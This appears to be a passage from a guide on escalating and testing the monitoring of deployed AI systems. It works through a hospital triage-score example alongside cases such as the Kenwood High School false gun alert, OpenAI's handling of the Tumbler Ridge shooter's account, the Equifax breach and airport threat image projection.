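### Counting back from a two-day limit

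The AI Act's shortest reporting limit, two days, covers widespread infringements, among other things. The hospital could encounter one if its system scored women with chest pain too low and hospitals in several other countries used the same model. Suppose an analyst finishes the monthly comparison at 22:00 on a Friday and finds the gap. On the cautious reading of the Act, the two days start when the hospital learns of the problem, so the escalation plan has to fit into 48 hours.

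| Latest time | Hours used | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 22:00 | 0 | The analyst finds the gap and calls the clinical safety lead |
| Friday 23:00 | 1 | The lead finishes triage, sets level B and decides whether to suspend the score |
| Saturday 00:00 | 2 | The hospital notifies the provider, then the distributor and the authority |
| Saturday 12:00 | 14 | The hospital's lawyer on call gives a first view on whether the case is reportable |
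| Sunday 00:00 | 26 | If the provider has not replied, the hospital starts writing the report itself |
| Sunday 12:00 | 38 | The provider, or the hospital in its place, files a first report |
| Sunday 22:00 | 48 | The limit expires |

The hospital sends the provider the notice before the legal review because the notice cannot wait. Under the Commission's draft guidance, the hospital waits 24 hours for the provider to respond before taking over the reporting. If it then needs 12 hours to write the report, it has to send the notice within 12 hours of the discovery to meet the 48-hour deadline (48 − 24 − 12), and that leaves no margin. Also, only the provider knows which other hospitals use the model, so without its answer the hospital may not be able to tell whether the infringement is widespread.

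A hospital that waited for the provider's office to open at nine on Monday would have used 59 hours. It might still be within the law, because a 1971 EU regulation requires time limits of two days or more to include at least two working days, which could move the deadline to Tuesday. But the Act also requires the provider to report at once, and the extra time doesn't help the women who arrive over the weekend.

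This case has the shortest legal deadline but is only level B, because no patient is in danger within the next 15 minutes. The hospital should record "possibly reportable" separately from the severity level. Otherwise staff will either miss legal deadlines for slow faults or label those faults emergencies to get a lawyer's attention.

### Google's burn-rate alerts

The hospital's levels depend on thresholds that somebody chose, but Google's engineers can derive theirs from how soon a person needs to act. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter in Google's handbook on running large online services, starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as answering 99.9% of requests correctly over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, the share of requests that can fail in that time before the service misses its objective.

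The burn rate is how fast a service uses up this budget, relative to the steady pace that would finish it on the last day. Thirty days contain 720 hours, so using 2% of the budget in one hour means a burn rate of 0.02 × 720, or 14.4. Google recommends three starting points.

| Budget used | Burn rate | Time until the budget is gone at that rate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% in 1 hour | 14.4 | 50 hours | Page the engineer on call |
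| 5% in 6 hours | 6 | 5 days | Page the engineer on call |
| 10% in 3 days | 1 | 30 days | Open a ticket for the next working day |

A fault that began on Friday evening with a burn rate of 14.4 would use up the month's error budget before Monday morning, which justifies waking an engineer. If the burn rate is 1, the budget will last for weeks, and the engineer will probably make a better repair after a night's sleep.

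Simpler rules send alerts too often or too late. If an alert went out whenever the error rate over ten minutes exceeded 0.1%, engineers could get 144 alerts a day, ignore all of them and still meet the objective. If the rate had to stay high for an hour first, a total outage would use 140% of the monthly budget before the alert went out. Google also checks a second window, one-twelfth as long as the first, and pages someone only if the burn rate is too high in both. The alert then stops within about five minutes of the repair, so people are less likely to investigate a problem that has already ended.

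The hospital could set a monthly budget for patients scored without an oxygen reading, say 5% when the normal share is 3%. If the share rose to 6%, a ticket would open after about two days, which is reasonable. If the link broke completely, the one-hour rule would page someone after about 43 minutes, while a rule of three missing readings in a row would do so after about 11. The short window would be useless because only one or two patients arrive in five minutes. Google warns about such low-traffic services, giving the example of one with ten requests an hour, where a single failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget.

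A large error budget can also prevent the alarm from firing. If the hospital tolerated 10% missing readings, even a total failure would have a burn rate of only 10, below the threshold of 14.4.

The larger difficulty is ethical, because an error budget counts all failures equally and allows a certain number before anyone is alerted. That is fine for web pages that users can reload. The hospital could budget for warning signs, such as missing readings, but should investigate every case in which a wrong score may have injured someone. It also couldn't calculate an hourly burn rate for wrong scores, because it finds out which scores were wrong only days later.

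### Emergency classes at US nuclear plants

Nuclear plants sort emergencies into four classes by their actual or potential effects and by the response they require, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Emergency Classification*. Because potential effects count, a plant does not have to wait for injuries before declaring an emergency. From least to most severe, the classes are Notification of Unusual Event, Alert, Site Area Emergency and General Emergency. The vast majority of events reported to the commission are routine, and it handles them outside this scheme.

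Staff assign the class by matching plant conditions to a table written in advance. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Emergency Planning for Nuclear Power Plants* explains the column for electrical power. If essential circuits lose grid power for more than 15 minutes, the plant declares an Unusual Event. If only one backup source is available, it declares an Alert, and if that source also fails, it declares a Site Area Emergency. A prolonged loss of all power is a General Emergency. The class rises as safeguards are lost, and most of the steps come before any radiation has escaped.

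An NRC training manual gives plant staff 15 minutes from the first indications of an event to classify it and declare an emergency. The NRC's *Nuclear Facility Response* allows the plant another 15 minutes after declaring a General Emergency to recommend sheltering or evacuation to the state or local government. All of this must happen within an hour of determining that an accident could affect the public. The first limit is unusual because it applies to a decision. Staff can't keep investigating until they are certain, and a supervisor reluctant to alarm the public has little time to argue about whether, for example, the grid supply has failed.

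An AI deployer can copy the time limit on deciding, and it can judge how serious an anomaly is by counting safeguards. At the hospital, a broken oxygen link is less serious if the model gives no score without a reading, and more serious if it scores patients anyway. It is worse still if the score sets the queue and no nurse checks it. Staff can observe all of this before they know whether any patient has been harmed.

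Instrument readings transfer less well to AI systems. A voltmeter shows whether a circuit has power, and engineers know what follows if it doesn't, but no gauge shows that a model undervalues women's chest pain or that a chatbot user who writes about guns intends to use one. For harms like these, the deployer has to base the trigger on someone's judgement, for example that two doctors independently think a score was dangerous. It can still set a time limit and treat the case as the higher level if they haven't agreed by then. This will produce some false alarms, and how much harm they do depends on what happens next, as an incident at a Maryland school showed in 2025.

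### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers drew guns on a student who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. The county's schools use Omnilert, an AI system that searches camera images for guns. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, that Omnilert's monitoring team had reviewed the image first, verified it because it resembled a gun, and forwarded it to the school district.

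The district's reviewers got it right. In Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: the alert goes out for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06: two district safety managers and an official working with the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- 7:17: the principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after hours.
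- 7:23: the first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Under the district's rules, only trained safety staff could validate or cancel an alert, and only a validated alert was supposed to lead to a call to the police. Principals received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". But the principal could also reach the police through the school's officer, without anyone having to check whether the alert was still open. The reviewers had cancelled the alert, but the principal hadn't noticed and believed it was still open.

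Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated how that happened. According to The Banner, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused to enlarge the image. The investigators thought that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed it only after trying to reach the safety staff and speaking to the police, who had by then cleared the grounds.

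Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. Adding recipients as a precaution also adds people who can miss a cancellation. Omnilert had sent the district thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% had required a call to the police. If 2,000 cancelled alerts had each gone to 15 people, and a recipient missed the cancellation and acted on the alert only once in 10,000 times, there would still be about three incidents like this one.

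The alert also lost information as it was passed on. The principal had an image that software had flagged and trained staff had rejected, but the officers had a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The police said that they responded appropriately "based on the information provided at the time", and the superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to WMAR, a local television station. Both statements may be true of the parts of the process they describe, even though the student had guns pointed at him.

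The district retrained administrators and its police partners in November 2025, reminded school officers of the after-hours procedure and told administrators to take any concerns directly to senior district staff. The inspector general also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with the Omnilert app so that everyone sees the same information, and holding training twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. The app and a shorter list of recipients will probably help more than the training, since even a trained principal can miss a text while looking at an image of an apparent gun. Requiring the precinct to call the safety office before sending officers would also help, if the call took seconds.

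The inspector general found that the system had shown no bias, reasoning that it looks at objects and movement and does not consider race. The student is Black, and his grandfather still believes that bias played a part. The system could still produce false alerts at a higher rate for Black students, and only comparing error rates between groups could rule that out.

Students sued over the incident in November 2026. *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held* (Eberhart, 2026) lists Omnilert, the school district and the county among the defendants. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that officials had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". The district says it had a protocol and that the reviewers followed it within two minutes. The allegation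 is stronger if it means that the protocol did nothing to stop a person outside the review from calling the police.

### The account that OpenAI banned

At Kenwood, a case was escalated after reviewers had closed it. Another case, connected to Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, reached the last step before referral to the police but went no further. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed two family members at home, then shot and killed five students and a teacher at a Tumbler Ridge school before dying by suicide. About two dozen other people were injured.

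Eight months earlier, in June 2025, OpenAI's automated system had flagged the same person's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and staff had reviewed it. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2026). The company's leaders decided against it, according to a copy of that report in the AI Incident Database, and OpenAI banned the account. The shooter then opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

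OpenAI says the case fell below its threshold. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Detection and triage had therefore worked, and the failure came at escalation. The way OpenAI closed the case made this worse, because banning the account stopped it from monitoring the person without reducing any danger they posed, and its system for detecting banned users who return missed them.

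Thirty lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but were overruled by the team responsible for public relations, led by Chris Lehane. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved or that investigators report to him, and said that public relations played no part. No court has ruled on the allegations. A written record of who recommended what, who decided and why would settle most of the dispute, and any escalation path should routinely produce one.

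OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referrals. It no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers one, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. The company also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of its automated thresholds. In July it announced that it would tell parents when a linked teenager's account breaks its rules on violence (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*).

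O'Leary wrote in a letter dated 26 February that work with experts on the criteria began "several months ago". If OpenAI was already using looser criteria before the shooting, applying them to accounts it had already banned might have brought this one up again. Canada's AI minister later said that the company would apply its new standards retroactively, but OpenAI did not specifically confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). Whenever an organisation lowers a threshold, it should apply the new rule to closed cases, starting with those that staff had disagreed about.

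Nobody can show that a call in June 2025 would have prevented an attack the following February. Outside reviews may clarify what police could have done. British Columbia's chief coroner has ordered an inquest that will examine the role of AI, according to JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. In April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was working on a report after gaining access to OpenAI's protocols, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026).

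### How low to set the threshold

After Tumbler Ridge, a lower threshold looks obviously right. After Kenwood it looks reckless. A simple formula shows what the choice depends on. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged person is really planning violence, *H* the harm that a referral to the police would prevent in that case, and *F* the harm that a referral does to an innocent person. On average, a referral does more good than harm when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*F*, which means when

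*q* > *F*/(*F* + *H*).

If preventing an attack does 999 times as much good as a false referral does harm, the company should refer anyone with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a real attacker. Near that threshold, almost everyone it refers is innocent.

The formula treats *H* as fixed, which makes low thresholds look better than they are. Too many referrals can overload the police, just as too many alerts wear down the people who read them. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 flagged accounts a year, and ten of them belong to people planning an attack. With a high threshold, it refers 100 accounts to the police, including four of the ten. With a low one, it refers 2,000, including eight. If the police could investigate 2,000 referrals as well as 100, the low threshold would expose four more attackers and lead to 1,896 more false accusations. But if the extra work halved their chance of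 stopping a real attack, the low threshold would lead to the same number of extra false accusations without preventing any more attacks.

Staff have to read private conversations to decide whether to refer a case to the police, so users lose privacy even when no referral follows. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argues that regulation should start with transparency. Companies would have to disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of their disclosures to the authorities, and the government would develop uniform rules if those standards proved too strict. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, wants a national threshold at which companies must alert the police. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, objects that companies currently set their own threshold and face no enforceable consequences when they get it wrong.

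Geist's order seems sensible, because a government that set a number now would be guessing. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline to compare them with (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). To judge whether that is too many or too few, an outsider would need to know how many accounts staff reviewed and how many referrals the police found credible. Transparency takes time, though, and a company can publish its threshold and still apply it badly.

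Much of the conflict between low and high thresholds disappears if the first response is mild. *F* is large when armed officers arrive and small when a trained person makes a phone call. At Kenwood, a coach or security guard could have walked over to look, though this would have put them in danger if there had been a real gun. OpenAI's notices to parents are another intermediate step, for cases that may not justify calling the police. An organisation can then set a low threshold for having a person check and a high one for any response that could hurt someone if the alert is wrong.

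The hospital has an easier choice. A needless suspension does little harm and is easy to reverse, so a low threshold makes sense unless suspensions become so frequent that nurses stop trusting the score or the alarms.

### When the person who can stop the system answers for it

Suppose the head of the emergency department chose the AI system, promised shorter waiting times and has to report them every month. That person knows the department best but also has the most to lose from switching the score off. Even an honest person will find it easier to read an ambiguous 2 a.m. alert as a glitch if acting on it could mean reporting longer waiting times.

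The Tumbler Ridge case has the same structure whichever account is correct. The plaintiffs say that people responsible for OpenAI's image decided whether to call the police. Kwon, the chief strategy officer, denied this and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. That doesn't show that commercial interests influenced the decision, but outsiders have only the company's word that they didn't. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told NPR that the wider problem is that no independent authority oversees such companies.

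An independent safety officer who decides whether to stop the system may not be in the building and may not understand the department. An officer who is unaffected by a shutdown may also stop the system too readily. US nuclear plants let their own staff declare an emergency. Because the staff also have reasons to avoid declaring one, the plants rely on fixed conditions, a short time limit and an outside regulator to ensure that they declare one when they should.

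The hospital can do something similar. The senior doctor can still suspend the score, but so can the nurse in charge and the clinical safety lead, and the head of department cannot reverse a suspension alone. If the analyst recommends suspending and the owner refuses, the patient-safety officer receives the refusal and the reasons within a day. The officer should report to the hospital's board, not the department. This adds little work when the owner was right to refuse, and an owner who keeps refusing has to explain the pattern to someone with no stake in the waiting times.

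### When only the provider can find the fault

The decision to suspend the system should depend only on what the hospital can observe. The hospital can see that women with chest pain get lower scores, but it can't open the model to find out why. The provider can, but it has its own reasons to blame the hospital's data, and its support desk may be closed. If a fault causes 20 wrong scores a day and the hospital leaves the system on from Friday at 22:00 until Monday at 9:00, about 49 more patients will get a wrong score while everyone waits to learn the cause.

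Staff can do some diagnosis themselves by keeping 50 old cases, with their inputs and scores, and rerunning them through the system in a test mode. If the scores match last month's, the model probably hasn't changed, and the fault is more likely to lie in the new data or in how that data reaches the model. If the scores differ, the provider has probably changed something. The test is less conclusive for systems whose answers vary between runs, and it won't reveal a bias that has been there since installation.

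The hospital's contract with the provider needs to include an emergency number that someone answers at night, response times that match the hospital's own severity levels, and the right to suspend the system without paying a penalty. It should also let the hospital return to the previous version and require the provider to tell the hospital about similar faults that other customers report. A small hospital may not get all of these terms from a large provider. The emergency number and the right to suspend matter most, because without them the hospital could be unable to meet its own deadlines.

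Staff should test the repaired version before restarting the score, even if the provider says it has repaired the fault. They should rerun the cases that went wrong, including patients with no oxygen reading, and check that the system now withholds a score.

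## How monitoring and escalation are tested

If the hospital's monitoring raises no alerts for a month, there may have been no faults, or the monitoring may have stopped. Staff would see the same empty screen in both cases. Suppose a fault occurs in one month out of ten and a working monitor catches 95% of faults. If the monitor is known to be working, a month without alerts leaves about a 0.6% chance of an undetected fault. If there is a 30% chance that the monitor has stopped, that figure rises to about 3.6%. Staff can't tell which figure applies without testing the monitor.

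### The expired certificate at Equifax

In 2017, Equifax, one of the three largest US credit-reporting companies, did not know that its device for detecting attacks in network traffic was not working properly. According to *Data Protection* (2018), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, attackers got in on 13 May through a known flaw in the software behind a website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. Over about 76 days, they reached the personal data of at least 145.5 million people. The device needed a digital certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, and that certificate had expired about ten months before the breach. The attackers used encrypted connections, which the device let through uninspected.

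On 29 July, an administrator making routine checks found the problem and replaced the certificate. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, and Equifax took the website offline the next day. Investigators later used the logs, which had recorded the attackers' commands throughout, to work out which of about 9,000 database queries had returned personal data.

The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* says the certificate had been expired for 19 months, whereas GAO's figure implies about a year by the time of the discovery. On either account, nobody was inspecting the encrypted traffic during the attack. The lapse was not isolated, as the committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

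Two other safeguards had failed unnoticed in March. Equifax circulated a warning about the software flaw, but the recipient list was out of date, so the people responsible for the repair never received it. A network scan a week later missed the flaw on the disputes website. GAO relied on Equifax's documents and officials for this account and did not independently check the company's security controls.

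### Test signals

A test signal is an artificial event, sent on a fixed schedule, that a working monitor must report. A second program raises an alarm if the report doesn't arrive. At Equifax, sending harmless encrypted traffic made to look like an attack every hour could have exposed the expired certificate within about an hour. A message confirming that the monitoring device was switched on would not have helped, because the device was running.

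Adam Shostack, a security specialist, asks on the Shostack + Friends Blog whether other organisations would notice if one of their dozens or hundreds of intrusion detectors went silent for a week. They would if they used hourly test signals and somebody responded whenever one went missing.

The hospital could send three invented patients without oxygen readings through the system every hour, under the code of a department that does not exist. The rule that gives an alert after three missing readings in a row would count each department separately, so the invented patients would not affect the count for real ones. If no alert arrived within ten minutes, the second program would call the data analyst. If the monitor broke just after a test, the failure would go unnoticed for at most 70 minutes.

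The second program should run on a different machine and use a different phone line, because otherwise one outage could stop both programs. The second program can also fail, so the analyst should check its record every morning.

These signals would not show that the real emergency department had stopped sending data, because a rule about three patients in a row cannot trigger when no patients appear. The hospital needs a separate alert for missing records. If an average of five patients an hour arrive at night, no patients would arrive by chance in only about one in 22,000 two-hour periods, so two hours without a new score is a reasonable threshold.

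### Replaying past incidents

A test signal shows that the monitor can report one simple fault. To test whether it would detect a complicated one, the hospital can run the log of a past incident through the current monitoring and record when the first alert appears. It should also replay logs from some quiet months to check for false alerts, because a monitor that alerts constantly would catch every past incident.

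Replay makes it easy to compare thresholds. In the ten-day CUSUM example, lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would have raised the alarm on day 8 instead of day 10. By the standard textbook figures, it would also have produced a false alarm about every 168 checks instead of every 465.

Testing a monitor on past incidents uses real faults with their messy details, but there are usually few of them, and staff have often adjusted the monitor to catch exactly those faults. Good results are therefore weak evidence that the monitor will catch new ones. Staff can set aside a few incidents when choosing thresholds and use them only for testing, or borrow incidents from other hospitals that use the same system. Both approaches require logs that contain the inputs.

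### Planted anomalies and airport X-rays

A planted anomaly is an artificial fault or case that someone inserts to see whether monitoring detects it. Unlike a replay, it can test both the software and the people who read cases, if they don't know which cases are artificial. OpenAI's staff do something similar when they test the company's monitoring of its coding agents.

Airports test screeners on a large scale with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the scan again without the added image, since the bag could also contain a real threat.

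In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million artificial threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who found more of the artificial threats were also more likely to pass the covert tests, with almost 50% higher odds for an increase of one standard deviation in the projection score.

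The projection scores overstated the screeners' performance, though. Screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower share than they found of the projected items. Their projection scores also rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether the screeners had improved or had learned to recognize the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images each year.

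Some projected threats look artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 of them and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray but 8% of those projected into bags.

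The effect on scores seems to be small. The same researchers tested 83 other screeners on these images, and *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) estimates that the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7% without threats at unnatural angles. A hospital's invented patients could be easier to recognise, for example if their vital signs are all round numbers. If reviewers recognise a fifth of the planted cases as artificial and catch 75% of the rest, they will score 80%.

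Planted cases can also help reviewers stay alert, since people tend to miss what they rarely see. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* describes a simulation of camera surveillance in which people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours, and about 25% when 25 appeared.

The benefit may not extend to problems that nobody plants. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment, planting extra targets raised the share of real targets they found from 68.0% to 75.6%. But when students had to look for two letters and the researchers planted only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Searching for a letter is much simpler than reading a patient's record, but a hospital that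 plants only missing oxygen readings still shouldn't expect its reviewers to get better at noticing mixed-up records.

### How many planted cases are enough

If a monitor misses 5% of faults, its chance of catching all 59 independent planted faults in a test is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If it catches all 59, testers can therefore be 95% confident that its miss rate is below 5%. The table gives the upper limit on the miss rate for other test results.

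| Planted cases | Missed | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 22% |
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The result holds only for faults like those planted, so the test gives no miss rate for faults that nobody thought to plant. Even among planted faults, if ten of the 59 cases involved women with chest pain and the monitor caught all ten, its miss rate for that group could still be as high as 26%.

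The cases also have to be independent. A program that counts missing readings will catch the same fault every time or never, so repeating the test adds almost nothing. Human reviewers' results may not be independent if many cases are planted in one shift. If the hospital planted its 59 cases in six batches, and a tired reviewer would have missed a whole batch, the test is closer to one with six cases than 59, and the highest plausible miss rate is 39%. After a model update, the hospital should restart the count.

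Judging individual reviewers takes more test cases than judging the monitoring as a whole. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needed about 100 projected threats per screener to compare screeners with minimal reliability, and nearly twice as many when most screeners scored highly. A hospital with three reviewers and 60 planted cases a quarter can therefore assess its monitoring overall, but it has too few cases to rank the reviewers.

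### Unannounced alerts

Even if reviewers catch every planted case, their alerts may not reach the right person because the phone number on the rota is wrong. An unannounced end-to-end alert tests the route from the first message to a decision-maker. One person sends a realistic alert, for example at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, and records when someone answers, when the alert reaches someone who can suspend the system, and when that person decides. Such a test could have exposed Equifax's outdated recipient list, because the people who should have replied would not have.

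The longest response time in a set of tests deserves as much attention as the median. Suppose six tests take 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 48 minutes to reach a decision. The median is 5.5 minutes, but a real incident handled as slowly as the sixth test would leave patients at risk for much longer. A few tests can easily miss the slow cases, and even 12 tests a year have only a 72% chance of including at least one of the slowest 10% of responses.

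The recipient has to believe the alert is real, so a controller should be ready to join the call and reveal the test as soon as the recipient announces a decision, before anyone acts on it. The message should be unable to leave the hospital, because an outsider who missed the explanation might act on it. The principal at Kenwood High School, for example, acted on an alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The controller should also cancel the test if the department is dealing with a real emergency.

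### Exercises with decision-makers

Alerting the right person is of limited use if that person hesitates or thinks someone else has to approve the decision. Exercises test for this by having the people who would make the decision work through an invented incident while an organiser gives them information gradually.

The hospital could base an exercise on the less urgent scores given to women with chest pain. The exercise begins on a Friday at 22:00 with the monthly comparison. The provider doesn't answer, the head of department objects by phone to switching the score off, and one doctor thinks the difference between women and men is real. The group has an hour to decide. Observers write down who decided, when, on what evidence, and whether anyone waited for permission they did not need. If somebody says "I would call the provider", the organiser should have them dial the number.

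In some exercises, the right decision should be to leave the score on, for example when a wave of influenza raises the urgent share. Otherwise participants will learn to expect a suspension every time, and the organiser won't find out whether they can tell when one is needed.

Governments have begun to hold exercises about AI. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran two on AI security incidents in 2024 and used them to write a playbook, which it published in January 2025. The playbook explains how companies and government can share information, but it does not report which decisions went wrong. The outside examination of OpenAI's agent monitoring revealed more about failures. It tested the technology rather than the decision-makers, but it found a gap in coverage that even perfect decisions could not have made up for.

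### The US nuclear drill indicator

US nuclear plants, whose emergency classes the hospital partly copied, must show how well their staff perform in tests. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) explains how the commission measures this. The measure covers three tasks: classifying an emergency, notifying the authorities outside the plant, and recommending protective action for the public. A task counts as a success only if staff do it both accurately and on time. The commission tracks the share of successes in drills, exercises and real events over the previous eight quarters. If the share falls below 90%, the commission increases its oversight, and if it falls below 70%, the commission takes specific action.

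The thresholds have a weak statistical basis. NRC staff used inspection reports from 1994 to 1997, assumed ten tasks per exercise and counted a task as a success unless an inspector had reported a problem. That gave 51 failures in about 1,410 tasks, or 96% success. They took the square root of the success rate as its standard deviation (9.7%), subtracted that from the success rate to get about 87%, and rounded up to 90%. The NRC concedes that this method may not be mathematically rigorous.

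The commission expected a plant to do roughly 120 tasks in two years. If the tasks are independent, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of only 1.8 percentage points for the success rate. A plant whose success rate fell from 96% to 91% would have more than twice as many failures, too many to be explained by chance, but would still be above the threshold.

Combining the tasks into one score can also hide a serious weakness. The commission estimates that only about five of a plant's 60 tasks a year are recommendations to protect the public. A plant that got all five wrong and everything else right would score 92%. The commission combined the tasks because it expected too few of them for three separate indicators. That is a fair statistical reason, but the hospital should still look at each step separately.

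A plant can raise its score by running more drills. A plant with 13 failures in 120 tasks scores 89%, and 40 more successful tasks would bring it to 92%. The commission came to see this as an advantage, because the extra drills give staff more practice. However, its reporting rules, as the NRC quotes them, bar plants from removing a task from the indicator because staff did it badly.

A plant could also use the same small team every time and coach it through "dress rehearsals" before the drill that counts. To make it much harder to rely on one team, the commission has a second indicator, the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event in the previous eight quarters. The threshold is 80%. The commission had no past data on which to base that figure, and some of its own inspectors thought it too lenient.

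### A quarterly plan for the hospital

The hospital could combine these methods as follows, with staff reading 20 cases a day.

| Test | How often | What it checks | What the hospital records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test signal | Every hour | Whether the monitor is working | Missing reports, and the time until someone knew |
| Replay | All past incidents and one quiet month each quarter | Detection | Detection delay and false alarms |
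| Planted anomalies | 60 a quarter, 20 of each of three kinds | Detection and reviewers | Share caught, for each kind |
| Unannounced alerts | 3 a quarter: a weekday, a night and a weekend | Contact and response times | Median and worst time to a decision; share reaching someone able to suspend within the limit |
| Exercise | 1 a quarter | Authority and judgement | The decision, its timing and the reasons |
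| Planned switch-off | Half an hour each quarter, with an extra nurse | The switch and the fallback | Whether the score disappears from every screen and the nurses keep up |

Staff read about 1,800 real cases a quarter, so the 60 planted ones make up about 3% of their reading, which is within the range that airports use. At two minutes each, the planted cases add two hours of reading, but preparing realistic ones would take much longer.

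Planted cases must never affect a patient's care, so nobody should alter a live patient's readings for a test. The hospital can instead invent patients, or copy old records and remove the names, and send these cases only to the reviewers' queue. If planted cases have visit numbers from a reserved range, the clinical software can reject any that reach the waiting list, the test orders or the nurses' screens by mistake. Reviewers would recognise that range, so their queue should show a random code instead for every case, real or planted.

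The patient-safety officer keeps the list of planted cases and reveals each one as soon as the reviewer decides, before any escalation. If the case is an altered copy of a recent real one, somebody must also read the original, for the same reason airport screeners re-examine the bag. The hospital marks the planted cases in its records, leaves them out of its baselines and error rates, and checks each week that the number removed equals the number planted.

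Suppose that in the first quarter reviewers catch 56 of the 60 planted cases, and all four misses are among the 20 mixed-up patient records. The three unannounced alerts are at level B, which allows an hour for a decision, and the decisions take 12, 19 and 71 minutes. Two of the three alerts reach, within the hour, someone able to suspend the score. On the Sunday night, neither the clinical safety lead nor the senior doctor answers, and the nurse in charge gets the alert only after it has moved up to level A.

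### What the hospital should change

The four misses are a reason to shorten the review interval. Reviewers caught 80% of the mixed-up records, and if each check has an 80% chance of finding a fault, a fault goes unnoticed for an average of three-quarters of the interval instead of half. To get back to the original average delay, the hospital would have to shorten a 3.65-day interval to about 2.4 days. If reviewers missed the records because they didn't know what a mixed-up record looks like, rather than by chance, they need instructions instead of more frequent reviews.

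The 71 minutes suggest a staffing problem, and the obvious fix is to add a third person to the Sunday rota. The hospital may also need more reviewers, depending on when the current ones miss cases. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023) followed 22 airport screeners who worked for up to an hour without a break. The share of projected threats the screeners found stayed steady at low and average workloads, and fell over time only when the workload was high. An earlier airport study cited in the paper found a drop from 94% to 87% after 30 minutes at a high rate of images. The hospital could compare the share of planted cases its reviewers miss in busy and quiet hours before deciding whether to hire someone or just spread the reading more evenly.

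Real incidents should lead to the same kind of changes. A post-incident review reconstructs what happened, identifies the delays and gives each repair an owner and a deadline. Suppose the hospital had not yet set its severity levels on the Tuesday when the oxygen readings stopped. The readings stopped at 2:00, and the alert went off at 2:35, when the third patient without a reading arrived. The analyst attributed the alert to routine maintenance until 3:50, and the doctor switched the score off at 4:00.

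Lowering the threshold from three missing readings to two would have saved about 12 minutes, but it would have caused a false alarm about every three days instead of every three months. The analyst's mistake caused a 75-minute delay. Sending such alerts straight to the senior doctor, with an automatic switch-off after 15 minutes, would have stopped the score by 2:50. The review should therefore keep the threshold and change the alert route. The hospital then adds the incident to the collection it replays each quarter.

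Equifax told GAO that, after the breach, it changed its reporting line so that its chief information security officer reports directly to the chief executive. Previously, the chief security officer had reported to the chief legal officer. The company also said it had installed a tool to detect misconfigurations. GAO did not assess whether these steps worked.

### When tests become performances

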